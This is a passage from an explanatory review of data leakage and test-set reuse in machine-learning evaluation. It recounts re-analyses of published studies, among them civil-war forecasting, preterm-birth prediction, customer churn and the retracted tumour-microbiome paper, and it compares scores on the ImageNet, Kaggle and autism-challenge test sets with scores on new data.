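L = Σ sim(x, x′),

summed over all pairs of cases x and x′ in different sets, while keeping the sets close to the sizes that the user wants. Finding the best split is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance efficiently. The program therefore groups similar cases into a few dozen clusters first and then assigns whole clusters to the sets. If one half of a pair falls in the training set and the other half in the test set, the program has to discard the pair.

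Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026), in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, used this program to re-examine four models that predict which small molecules an enzyme acts on. The published split kept every test enzyme at most 80% identical to any training enzyme but did not separate the small molecules. The dataset has 12,010 enzymes and only 1,354 small molecules, and many of the molecules therefore occur with several enzymes. The researchers retrained all four models for each split.

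| Split | AUC of the four models |
|---|---|
| Published split | 0.93–0.96 |
| Similar enzymes kept together | 0.88–0.91 |
| Each small molecule in one set only | 0.57–0.79 |
| Similar small molecules kept together | 0.55–0.56 |
| Similar enzymes and similar molecules kept together | 0.52–0.55 |

The published scores were only slightly too high for predicting which familiar molecules a new enzyme acts on, but they were badly misleading for new kinds of molecules. Part of the drop may come from the dataset's negative cases. Its creators paired each enzyme with three molecules that closely resemble its real partner and assumed that the enzyme does not act on them. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues question this assumption because similar molecules often interact with the same enzymes.

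Splitting by date does not remove similarity of this kind. In their *Addendum* (2026), Joeres and colleagues calculated a scaled version of L for several splits of PLINDER, a collection of protein–molecule complexes. It was 0.368 for a split by date and 0.068 for the collection's own strictest split by similarity. A split by date can still be appropriate. If chemists keep making variants of known molecules, a model's future cases will also resemble its training data, and the split reproduces that resemblance.

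### The dispute over maps

Ecologists use predictive models to map whole regions from measurements at a limited number of places. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. They combined the field plots into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares and trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass, the weight of its living trees per hectare. The model's 36 features covered satellite images, climate and terrain.

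In ten-fold cross-validation with random folds, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass (R² = 0.53), with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart, so nearly every test square had informative neighbours in the training data. When Ploton and colleagues grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out one cluster at a time, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average biomass everywhere would have given an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

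They also tested the model on single squares after deleting all training squares within a certain radius. R² was 0.50 with no deletions, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km, and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every radius. The satellite and climate data were distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 km, so the forest model could use them to identify the location and reproduce the biomass found nearby. A common check for spatial patterns in a model's errors did not reveal the problem.

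Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues replied with a paper whose title states their position, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021). They define a map's error as a property of the whole map,

RMSE = √((1/N) Σ (ẑ_i − z_i)²),

where N is the number of squares, ẑ_i the predicted value in square i and z_i the true one. A random sample of all the squares gives a sound estimate of this error, even if some of the sampled squares lie next to training squares. Some of the map's other squares do too, and on average a random sample contains them in the right proportion. Deliberately testing only on distant squares leaves out the parts of the map that are easiest to predict.

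Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument on part of the Amazon basin, using an existing biomass map as the truth to calculate each model's real error. They drew 500 training samples of 500 squares each under each of three designs (evenly spaced, random and clustered). Cross-validation with random folds gave almost unbiased estimates of the error for the evenly spaced and random samples, but underestimated it for the clustered ones. The two spatial methods that Ploton and colleagues had used overestimated the error under all three designs, and deleting training squares within a radius (here 350 km) gave estimates that were far too high. A separate random sample of 500 test squares gave unbiased estimates under all three designs.

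These results do not contradict Ploton's. The African plots lay in dense clusters with large unmeasured areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues agree that random folds are too optimistic for clustered samples. The two teams disagree about the remedy. A simplified calculation with Ploton's figures shows why neither kind of fold can be right for every map. Suppose that a share f of a map's squares lie close to training squares and have an error of 56.5 tonnes, and that the rest are more than 100 km away and have an error of 82. The error of the whole map is then

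√(f × 56.5² + (1 − f) × 82²).

It is 59.5 tonnes if 90% of the map's squares are close to a training square, 70.4 if half are, and 79.8 if only 10% are. The estimate from random folds would be correct if every square were close, and the estimate from the 44 clusters, 77.5 tonnes, would be correct if about 20% were.

Wadoux and colleagues also object that Ploton's team did not measure how strongly biomass is related to the model's features, but this overlooks the comparison with coordinates. An ecologist may want to know whether satellite images contain information about biomass, as well as how accurate the map is. The map's average error cannot answer the first question, because a model can be accurate near the field plots just by repeating nearby measurements. Ploton's distance tests are good evidence that the features added little in this case, whatever the error of the whole map was.

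Later work has taken a more intermediate position. In *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (2022), De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, including Wadoux and Heuvelink, gave more weight to test errors from sparsely sampled areas. This reduced the bias for moderately clustered samples. For the most strongly clustered samples, splitting the data into geographical blocks gave the estimates closest to the real error, although they were still biased. According to Nowosad and Meyer (2026), researchers accept that an independent random sample of the mapped area is ideal, but still disagree about what to do when there isn't one, which is common.

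### Matching the test cases to the intended use

Linnenbrink and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM cross-validation*, choose folds by distance. Their method first measures how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point. It then looks for folds in which the distances from test points to training points have the same distribution. The folds are much like random ones when the training points cover the map evenly, and further apart when the points are clustered. In simulations, the method gave reasonably reliable estimates for both kinds of sample.

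Lavertu and colleagues recommend almost the same procedure for molecules. A team should collect examples of the molecules it will use the model on, measure how similar each one is to its nearest training molecule, and set the split threshold so that the test molecules have about the same similarities. Under both methods, test cases should be as far from the training data as the cases the study makes claims about, and the same rule applies to dates and people.

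A stricter split therefore underestimates performance when the intended cases are close to the training data. Suppose a laboratory plans to make small changes to known peptides, so nearly all its candidates will be at least 80% identical to a training peptide. For such peptides, the random split in the Refnd study gave correlations of 0.729 for the neural network and 0.631 for the linear model. The strictest split gave 0.505 for the neural network and 0.516 for the linear model. A laboratory that relied on the strictest split would expect much worse predictions than it would get, and it would choose the linear model, which is worse for its purpose. Joeres and colleagues give the same warning about their own program, whose splits lead to "overly pessimistic" results if future cases will resemble the training data. The strictest split would be right for a laboratory looking for entirely new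 peptide families.

Matching works only if the measure of distance reflects what makes a case easy to predict. Graber and colleagues found two proteins whose sequences were only 53% identical but whose binding sites were the same. A split that only prevents training and test proteins from being more than 80% identical, like the published enzyme split, could put one of them in the training set and the other in the test set. With forecasts, nobody can sample the future cases in advance. A team can hold out its most recent records and leave the same time gap between training and test data as it expects in use, but the score will still be too high if the pattern later changes faster than it did in the past.

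## Published results recomputed with the split corrected

A re-analysis starts with a published result. The re-analyst obtains the data, and preferably the code, looks for the step that let test data influence the model, corrects it and reruns the rest of the analysis. The original claim may survive with a lower score or fail. An experiment with a planted error can also show how much a mistake adds to a score, but the experimenter chooses the mistake.

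### Forecasting civil war: the first critique

For decades, political scientists used logistic regression to study which countries were at risk of civil war. In 2016, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues reported in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression* that a random forest predicted civil wars far better than three well-known logistic models. Their data covered 7,140 country-years (one country in one year), and a civil war began in 115 of them, or 1.6%. On new data from years after 2000, they reported an AUC of 0.94 for the forest and between 0.69 and 0.90 for the logistic models. They also reported that the forest correctly predicted nine of the 20 outbreaks in the new data, while the logistic models predicted none.

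*Political Analysis* received two independent critiques in 2017. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018) wrote one of them, *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*. They compared the 2016 paper with its code and concluded that the main scores came from the data the team had used to train and tune the forest. The posted code also drew 737 probabilities at random from the predictions for the training data and paired them with the 737 new cases, instead of making predictions for those cases. The file of new cases lacked some of the model's features, so the forest could not have run on it.

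Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then trained the forest on the years 1945 to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. One of their measures was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if a model finds most of the wars without raising many false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.02, the share of positive cases. The forest scored 0.43 on its training data and 0.07 on the later years. It may have had a little predictive skill, but much less than the published scores implied.

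Muchlinski and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, admitted two significant errors. Two of their figures were wrong, as the other critic, Yu Wang, had pointed out, and they had posted the wrong code and data for the test on new cases. They had since lost parts of the original code and data, but insisted that they had run the test. They rebuilt both from scratch, obtained results close to the published ones, and stood by their findings. They suggested that 1989 was a bad year to split the data because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars.

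They also cited two other papers in support. Wang had found that the forest outperformed logistic regression, and Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) had found a similar advantage even though they also divided the data at the end of the 1980s. It later emerged that both papers had used Muchlinski's data file, so they were not independent confirmation.

Gill (2018), the journal's editor, writes in *Adventures in Replication* that its staff had run the original code before publication without finding the errors. Running the code can show that it produces the published numbers, but someone has to read it to check that the numbers come from a valid test.

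### The error that the first critics missed

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the case several years later. The appendix to their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), reports that Muchlinski's team had filled in the missing values of the training and test data together. Neither critique had identified this error, and it was still in Muchlinski's revised code.

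This matters little when few values are missing, but more than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, which the 2016 paper did not mention. The test data had no values for 70 of the 90 features. Nearly all of the forest's input data for the test cases therefore came from the procedure that filled the gaps.

That procedure, a function called rfImpute, fills gaps using the values of similar cases, and it uses the outcome to help decide which cases are similar. It therefore tended to fill gaps in test cases labelled as the start of a war with values typical of wars in the training data, and gaps in those labelled as peace with values typical of peace. The forest had learned the same patterns from the training data, so it could predict the labels from the filled-in values.

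Median-filling had almost no effect in the experiments on tabular data, but it ignores the labels, and far fewer values were missing there.

Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate the effect with the forest's most important feature, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily. The filled-in values did not overlap at all, and those for peace lay within a narrow range. A random forest can learn that a narrow range indicates peace. Logistic regression can only learn that the risk of war rises or falls as a feature increases, so it gained less from the error.

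Kapoor and Narayanan also ran a simulation with one feature and two equally common outcomes, in which the feature's average was one standard deviation higher for one outcome than for the other. With complete data, no model could be right about more than 69% of cases. With 95% of the values missing, the limit without leakage would be about 51%, because a model would have to guess for nearly every case. When they filled in the missing values with Muchlinski's method, the random forest's accuracy rose as they deleted more of the data.

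To correct the civil war analysis, they used a different program that learned to fill in missing values from the training data alone. The random forest's AUC fell to 0.64, from 0.95 in their reproduction of the original analysis. The logistic models' AUCs fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.54–0.68. The error had raised every model's AUC, and the random forest's the most.

The corrected scores are poor estimates of how well anyone can forecast civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor one, however carefully researchers fill the gaps. With only about 20 outbreaks among 737 cases, each AUC also has a standard error of roughly 0.07, too large to distinguish the forest's 0.64 from the best logistic model's 0.68. The re-analysis removes the evidence that the forest was better without showing that logistic regression is.

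### Three more papers on civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in three other papers that claimed an advantage for complex models. The table compares the best complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression, before and after correction. The scores are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Logistic, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic, corrected |
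|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Colaresi and Mahmood, and Wang, made their own splits of the main data file instead of using the test set with the 95% gap. Muchlinski's team had already filled in that file's missing values, which made up about 17% of the total and included about half of the values for agricultural exports. Any split of the file would have had the same problem, because the filled-in values on both sides already reflected the outcomes. The completed file also listed 777 rows as peace where the original data did not record whether a war had begun.

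In the second of the two critiques, Wang found real mistakes in Muchlinski's figures and then used the same file to report that two other methods, both based on boosted trees, were better still. After correction, their advantage over the best logistic model shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan also tested the models on later years instead of by cross-validation, the best complex model scored 0.77 and the best logistic model 0.80.

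The corrections for these two papers may be incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan filled in missing values separately for the training and test data, but they still used rfImpute, which needs the outcome of every case. The test labels could therefore still influence the test features. They describe their corrected scores as a possible upper bound because a forecaster may have to predict cases one at a time, without a batch of cases from which to fill in missing values. Any remaining leakage would probably favour the complex models, as it did before, so a stricter correction is unlikely to restore their advantage.

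The paper by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had a different fault, which a better split would not have fixed. Its features included variables that revealed the outcome, such as whether other datasets recorded a civil war in that country and year, and how long the war was expected to last, which was blank unless a war had begun.

Removing the sources of data leakage lowered the accuracy of the paper's best complex model from 99.0% to 97.4%, slightly below the 97.5% achieved by a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome. That rule is accurate because the paper predicted whether a war was under way, and most wars last more than a year. The paper had compared its models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time, so readers could not see how little the models added.

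Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for their responses to drafts of the re-analysis, but do not report what they said.

### Preterm birth and oversampling

Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen can record the electrical activity of the uterus, and many researchers have tried to predict preterm birth from these recordings. Much of this work uses one public database of 300 recordings, of which only 38 come from pregnancies that ended in preterm birth. Several teams reported near-perfect predictions.

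Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, traced many of these results to oversampling before the split. Balancing the classes requires adding 224 artificial preterm cases to the 38 real ones, so about 85% of the preterm cases are then artificial. After a random split, nearly every preterm test case will be closely related to cases in the training data. Most of the preterm test cases will also be artificial, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would perform on real pregnancies.

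When the researchers rebuilt the published analyses, they could reach the near-perfect scores only by oversampling all the data before the split. This is stronger evidence than a lower score from a new model, because the new model might just be worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan's running list of leakage, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website, records errors in 21 of the 24 preterm-birth studies reviewed. That count combines three kinds of flaw, which makes the size of the problem easy to overstate. Eleven of the 24 studies had oversampled their data before splitting it.

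### Customer churn and the 99% claim

Companies use models to predict which customers are about to leave, or "churn". A popular churn dataset, released by IBM, describes 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, 26.5% of whom left. A frequently cited 2022 study reported an accuracy of 99.01% on it, and several others reported between 95% and 99%.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested whether oversampling before the split could inflate such scores. He trained ten types of model on 15 random splits, oversampling with SMOTE either before splitting the data or, correctly, on the training set alone. Average accuracy fell from 84.0% when he oversampled first to 76.8% when he split first. The F1 score, which combines the share of departing customers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right, fell from 0.84 to 0.58.

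Roy's headline figure for the inflation in F1 is 13.1 percentage points, about half the difference between those two scores, because it averages the SMOTE runs with runs that showed no inflation. Those other runs gave more weight to departing customers instead of creating artificial ones. Their lack of inflation is expected, because without SMOTE the only step left before the split was rescaling, which has almost no effect.

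Leakage accounts for only part of the 26-point rise in F1. Oversampling before the split also raises the share of leavers in the test set from 26.5% to 50%. F1 is higher when the positive class is more common, even if the model is no better at telling the classes apart. The average scores from the correct analysis imply that the models found about 60% of the leavers and wrongly flagged about 17% of the other customers. With the same error rates on a balanced test set, F1 would be about 0.68 and accuracy about 71%.

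The change in the test set therefore accounts for about ten of the 26 points in F1, but it makes the inflation in accuracy look smaller. On a balanced test set, accuracy would have risen from about 71% to 84%, or 13 points instead of seven. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg had warned of a related error in their civil war paper. They discarded cases of the common class from pure noise data before cross-validation, and the scores rose well above their true values.

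AUC is a cleaner measure because it does not depend on how common each class is. In Roy's average of the SMOTE and weighted runs, it rose by 0.054. If the weighted runs contributed nothing to that rise, as with accuracy and F1, oversampling before the split raised the AUC by about 0.11.

Roy also found that about 36.6% of the artificial cases in the training data had at least one "parent" in the test set. Chance alone would give 36% (1 − 0.8²), because the test set held 20% of the data and each artificial case had two parents.

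None of this explains the 2022 study's accuracy of 99.01%. Roy did not reproduce that study and expressly does not attribute its score to leakage. His own models averaged only 84%, even with the error. The 2022 study used a variant of SMOTE that also deletes cases whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other class. If the deletion came before the split, it would have removed many of the hardest test cases, which could raise accuracy much further. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require rerunning the study.

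### Microbes in tumours

In March 2020, *Nature* published a paper by Rob Knight's group at the University of California San Diego reporting that different cancers contain different microbes. From traces of microbial DNA in tumour and blood samples, the group's models could tell cancer types apart with near-perfect accuracy. The study helped launch a company, Micronoma, and other papers had cited it 610 times before its retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

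Abraham Gihawi and his colleagues found the first sign of a problem when they looked at which microbes the models associated with each cancer. The New York Times (2023) reported that adrenal tumours seemed to contain a virus known only from shrimp, and that bladder cancer seemed to attract bacteria known only from seaweed.

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-analysed the data and found two fundamental errors. The first was that most of the DNA sequences identified as bacterial were human. The reference database of microbial genomes contained errors that the sequence-matching methods did not catch, which produced millions of false detections.

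The second error leaked information about the labels into the features. Before training the models, Knight's group had used all the samples to normalise the counts of microbial sequences, aiming to remove differences caused by how laboratories process samples. Gihawi and colleagues found that the normalised values differed between cancer types even for microbes that had not been detected at all.

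A microbe count that is zero in every sample contains no information about cancer. Any differences after normalisation must come from other information the procedure used, such as how much DNA was sequenced, where, and from what kind of sample. In a collection where particular hospitals and laboratories handled particular cancers, that information is closely related to the cancer type. Normalisation could then turn all the zeros from adrenal tumours into one value and the zeros from other tumours into a different one, and a decision tree could identify the adrenal tumours with a single cut between the two values.

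Holding out samples could not reveal this, because the procedure had marked the training and test samples in the same way. Site corrections in brain imaging can fail in the same way. Splitting the samples before normalisation would have only partly fixed the problem here, because most of the DNA counted was human.

Knight's group defended its conclusions in the journal *Oncogene* in early 2024. It reported that when it analysed each batch of samples separately, the models predicted cancer types about equally well from raw and normalised data. It also reported that differences between cancers remained after it removed human DNA more thoroughly. If correct, these results mean that normalisation was not the only source of the signal. But raw counts could differ between cancers for reasons other than microbes living in the tumours, such as contamination. *Nature* retracted the original paper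 in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors.

The retraction leaves open whether tumours have microbes of their own. Steven Salzberg, who helped re-analyse the data, told the medical news site MDedge, "I can't prove there's no cancer microbiome". He claims that the microbes reported in the 2020 paper were false positives.

### Which papers get re-analysed

When a re-analyst changes one step and the result disappears, the original paper no longer supports its claim, whatever explains the original score. Kapoor and Narayanan point out on the Princeton University website that this does not prove the claim wrong. A better study might still find that complex models forecast civil wars more accurately than logistic regression.

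These cases are poor evidence of how often published studies fail to separate their data. The preterm-birth and tumour studies attracted attention because their results looked too good or made no biological sense. Researchers have less reason to spend months checking an unremarkable result, so such failures are probably more common among re-analysed papers than among published papers in general.

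The civil war review is less affected by this problem, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not pick papers that looked suspicious. They began with 124 papers and kept the 15 that both predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data. They then checked all 12 that shared their complete code and data. Four had leakage, and they were the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models over logistic regression. The overall rate of four in 12 therefore understates the risk of leakage in papers that make surprising claims.

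That rate is very uncertain. Even if the 12 papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 65%. The papers are also not independent, since three of the four failures come from one team's way of filling in missing values. Similarly, according to Gihawi and colleagues, more than a dozen later studies used the tumour data and are probably invalid too.

Requiring open code and data introduces another bias, and its direction is unknown. Researchers who share their code and data may be more careful than those who do not, in which case the errors in open papers would understate the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found any of the civil war errors by reading the papers alone, so the review would have missed any similar errors in the three papers without complete code and data.

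## Scores on old test sets compared with scores on new data

A re-analysis needs the original data and usually the code. Researchers who have only the finished model can still check its published score by running the model on newly collected cases. These cases did not exist when the model was developed, so the new score is free of test-set reuse and usually of leakage too.

The difference between the two scores is harder to interpret. Let A_old and A_new be the model's accuracy on the old and new test cases, and let P_old and P_new be its accuracy over the whole populations from which those cases came. Then

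A_old − A_new = (A_old − P_old) + (P_old − P_new) + (P_new − A_new).

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's error rates on the old and new test sets into three terms. Leakage and test-set reuse both raise the first term. The second is the effect of a changed population, such as harder images or patients from another hospital, and the third is sampling error. If a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, leakage may explain all ten points or none of them. Similar scores do not prove that the original was sound, since easier new cases can hide an inflated original score.

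Further comparisons can separate the causes. If leakage is responsible, the old score should fall once researchers remove the overlap between the training and test data. If reuse is responsible, scores on new data should drop more for later models than for earlier ones, because the later models' developers had seen more scores on the same test set. A second random sample from the original population rules out a change of population, but it may contain the same leak. For example, new recordings may include people from the training data, whom the model can recognise.

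### New test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, after both had been standard tests of image classification for almost ten years. It was well known that most papers had both developed and tested their ImageNet models on the same images, which were officially the validation set.

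The researchers copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they used photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, with a sampling error of about one point.

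Recht and colleagues concluded that a decade of test-set reuse was unlikely to have caused the drop. The models ranked in almost the same order on the new images as on the old ones. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, so the later models had not gained their advantage by fitting the old test images.

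The researchers favor the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked at least ten workers whether each photograph showed a given object, and recorded the share who said yes. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, using a different rule based on this share to select the images for each set. The share averaged 0.71 for the original images.

| Rule for choosing new images | Average share of workers saying yes | Change in average accuracy |
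|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of shares as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet the choice of rule alone moved accuracy by about 14 points.

The evidence from the ranking has a gap, which Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, and the order of the models would then have stayed the same. The slope of 1.1 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because harder images would produce such a slope by themselves. In a simple model that the researchers propose, image difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a model with skill s has accuracy

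Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder only on average, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every model. The early network AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. An equal shift would take the best model from 82.9% to 73.7%, and it actually scored 72.2%. The later model may have lost the extra 1.5 points through reuse, or the new images may have varied more in difficulty. In either case, a growing effect of reuse explains little of the model's 10.7-point drop.

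Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why the new images were harder even though Recht's team had matched the workers' answers. With only about ten workers per image, the measured share who say yes is quite noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for clarity, but the new candidates came unfiltered from Flickr. If eight of ten workers say yes to an unfiltered photograph and to an ImageNet photograph, the unfiltered one's score is more likely to be too high by chance. In one illustrative version of the Engstrom team's model, matching with ten workers produces a test set in which 29% of the images are effectively drawn straight from the unfiltered pool.

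Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from both sets to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of workers judged that an original image matched its label, compared with 80.7% for a new image, although the first measurement had put the new images slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias in that measurement, they could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy. Unless the new images were easier in some other respect, reuse and leakage together cannot account for much more than that.

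### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner test of the effect of reusing test data. Kaggle divides each competition's test cases, normally at random, into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public score after every submission, but their private score, which decides the winner, stays hidden until the end. Because both parts come from the same population, the public score minus the private score measures the effect of reuse plus sampling error.

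In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was between −2 and +2 points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, which the researchers mostly attributed to very small test sets or splits that were not truly random. In one of the five, the test data were recordings of brain activity from only seven people.

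The most successful competitors had the most opportunity to fit the public cases, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% of submissions. In two of the four competitions with the most submissions, this group's public and private scores differed by about one point, with the public score higher in one competition and the private score higher in the other. In statistical tests, large gaps were more common than a random split should produce, especially among the top submissions, so reuse may have had a small effect. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against this effect.

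Researchers who tune on their own test data have weaker safeguards than Kaggle competitors, who do not have the test labels and know that a hidden score will decide the prize. These researchers may have the labels, and they can report the same score that guided their tuning.

The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) draws on the ImageNet and Kaggle studies to argue that overfitting was not the main problem with shared test sets. Its argument concerns how the models rank, which is what matters to a researcher choosing between two networks. But a ranking can be correct even when every score in it is too high, and a hospital needs to know how often a model will be right.

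### Why reuse did less harm than the worst case

The worst-case bounds for adaptive reuse allow much more inflation than the ImageNet and Kaggle studies found. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the difference to the similarity of real models. Across pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models, both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors.

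If models are about 76% accurate and agree on 85% of images, their errors have a correlation of about 0.6. By the best-of-k formula, the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain about 0.6 points from luck on ImageNet's 50,000 test images if their errors were independent, and about 0.4 points with this correlation. Similarity therefore reduces the gain, but the gain is small mainly because the test set is large. Mania and colleagues calculate that if the models are fixed in advance, a developer could test about 257,000 of them on those images and still expect every score to be within one point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

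Developers' habits may also limit overfitting to the test set. Blum and Hardt argued that when analysts act only on scores that beat the previous best, they learn little about the test set from the other scores. Feldman and colleagues found that a test set with many classes, such as ImageNet's, is harder to overfit. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these mechanisms.

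Tuning can also choose good settings when the validation score is unreliable. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for tuning runs in which the search settled on a configuration that looked better on validation data but performed worse on an outer test set. It found no such effect in about 60% of runs. This suggests that the choice of configuration in those runs was sound, but it does not show that the validation scores were accurate.

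Less is known about comparisons in which every team tunes on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated this case. The scores may not be inflated equally, even though some researchers may consider such comparisons fair because all the models have the same advantage. A model with more settings to adjust gives its developers more chances to fit the test cases.

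### A blind contest to predict autism

Reuse can do more harm when the data are few and noisy. *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 contest to predict autism from brain scans, in which a group of French researchers offered prize money for the ten best entries. The 146 competitors received data on 1,150 people, 549 of them with autism, and could cross-validate their methods on these data as often as they liked. They submitted code, which the organisers trained on the public data and scored on data from 967 other people, which the competitors never saw.

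As the contest went on, scores on the public data rose without a comparable rise on the private data. Methods with a public AUC above 0.8 scored lower on the private data, while those between 0.6 and 0.8 performed about equally well on both. The deep-learning entries overfitted most. Overfitting occurred even though the competitors knew, as on Kaggle, that only the private score would count.

A combination of the ten best entries had an AUC of 0.80 on the private data. Used for screening, it would detect 88% of people with autism but wrongly flag half of those without it. The AUC may be slightly too high, because the organisers used the private scores to choose the ten entries. They also at first overlooked 56 people who were in both the public and the private data, but removed them before the published analysis.

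After the contest, the organisers tested the combination on 628 people from EU-AIMS, a European autism study, and its AUC was 0.72. The competitors could not have tuned their methods on these people or on the private data, so most of the drop was most likely caused by the change in population. Traut and colleagues suspect that IQ, which was lower on average in EU-AIMS, contributed to the drop. Sex may also have contributed. In the private data, 32% of the people without autism were female, compared with 12% of those with autism. In EU-AIMS, the shares were 35% and 27%. If the models relied on signs of a person's sex in the scans, those signs would have been less useful in EU-AIMS.

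Some published studies report far better results. Traut and colleagues mention one that claimed an accuracy above 95% with only 92 people, and doubt that such a small study can support the claim. Other near-perfect scores come from studies that added questionnaires to the scans. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined two widely used questionnaire datasets with 1,758 records in total. In every record, the "diagnosis" depended only on the total of the ten answers. A total of at least four meant autism for toddlers, and at least seven meant autism for adults, so a model that has the answers only needs to learn the sum.

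The same researchers audited a pipeline that combined these questionnaires with brain scans and had a reported balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two classes) of 0.999. Removing the questionnaires lowered it to 0.637. The code also contained real failures of separation, such as keeping the model version that did best on the held-out hospital. With all the faults corrected and a simpler model in place of the original network, balanced accuracy was 0.632. Most of the inflation came from the questionnaires, which were an improper feature. A blind test on new questionnaires would not have exposed the problem, because the new labels would have followed the same rule.

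Ubaida and colleagues also show how a change of population can make a model look better. Their best single model had an AUC of 0.679 when they held out each of 17 scanning sites in turn. When they set aside three of the four largest sites and trained on the other 14, its AUC on those three sites was 0.738. The three sites were easier. In the first analysis, the model's AUCs there were 0.754, 0.716 and 0.797, an average of about 0.75 when weighted by the number of people. The 0.738 was slightly below that average, as one would expect with less training data.

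### Test data inside pretraining data

New test cases are no protection if the model has already been trained on them. Many studies now start from a model that another organisation has pretrained on a large, general collection of data. For language models, that collection includes much of the public web, and it may contain the election result, share price movement or exam answer that a study asks the model to predict. Apicella and colleagues describe a similar risk in brain imaging, where a network may have been pretrained on scans from some of the people in the test set.

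A study's own split can't prevent a leak that happened before the study began. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this parametric leakage, since the information is stored in the model's parameters. In feature leakage, by contrast, the researchers give the model information that was not available by the forecast date. Financial records can cause feature leakage without anyone noticing. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model that "predicts" Enron's share price in 2000 from such a database is using figures from 2002.

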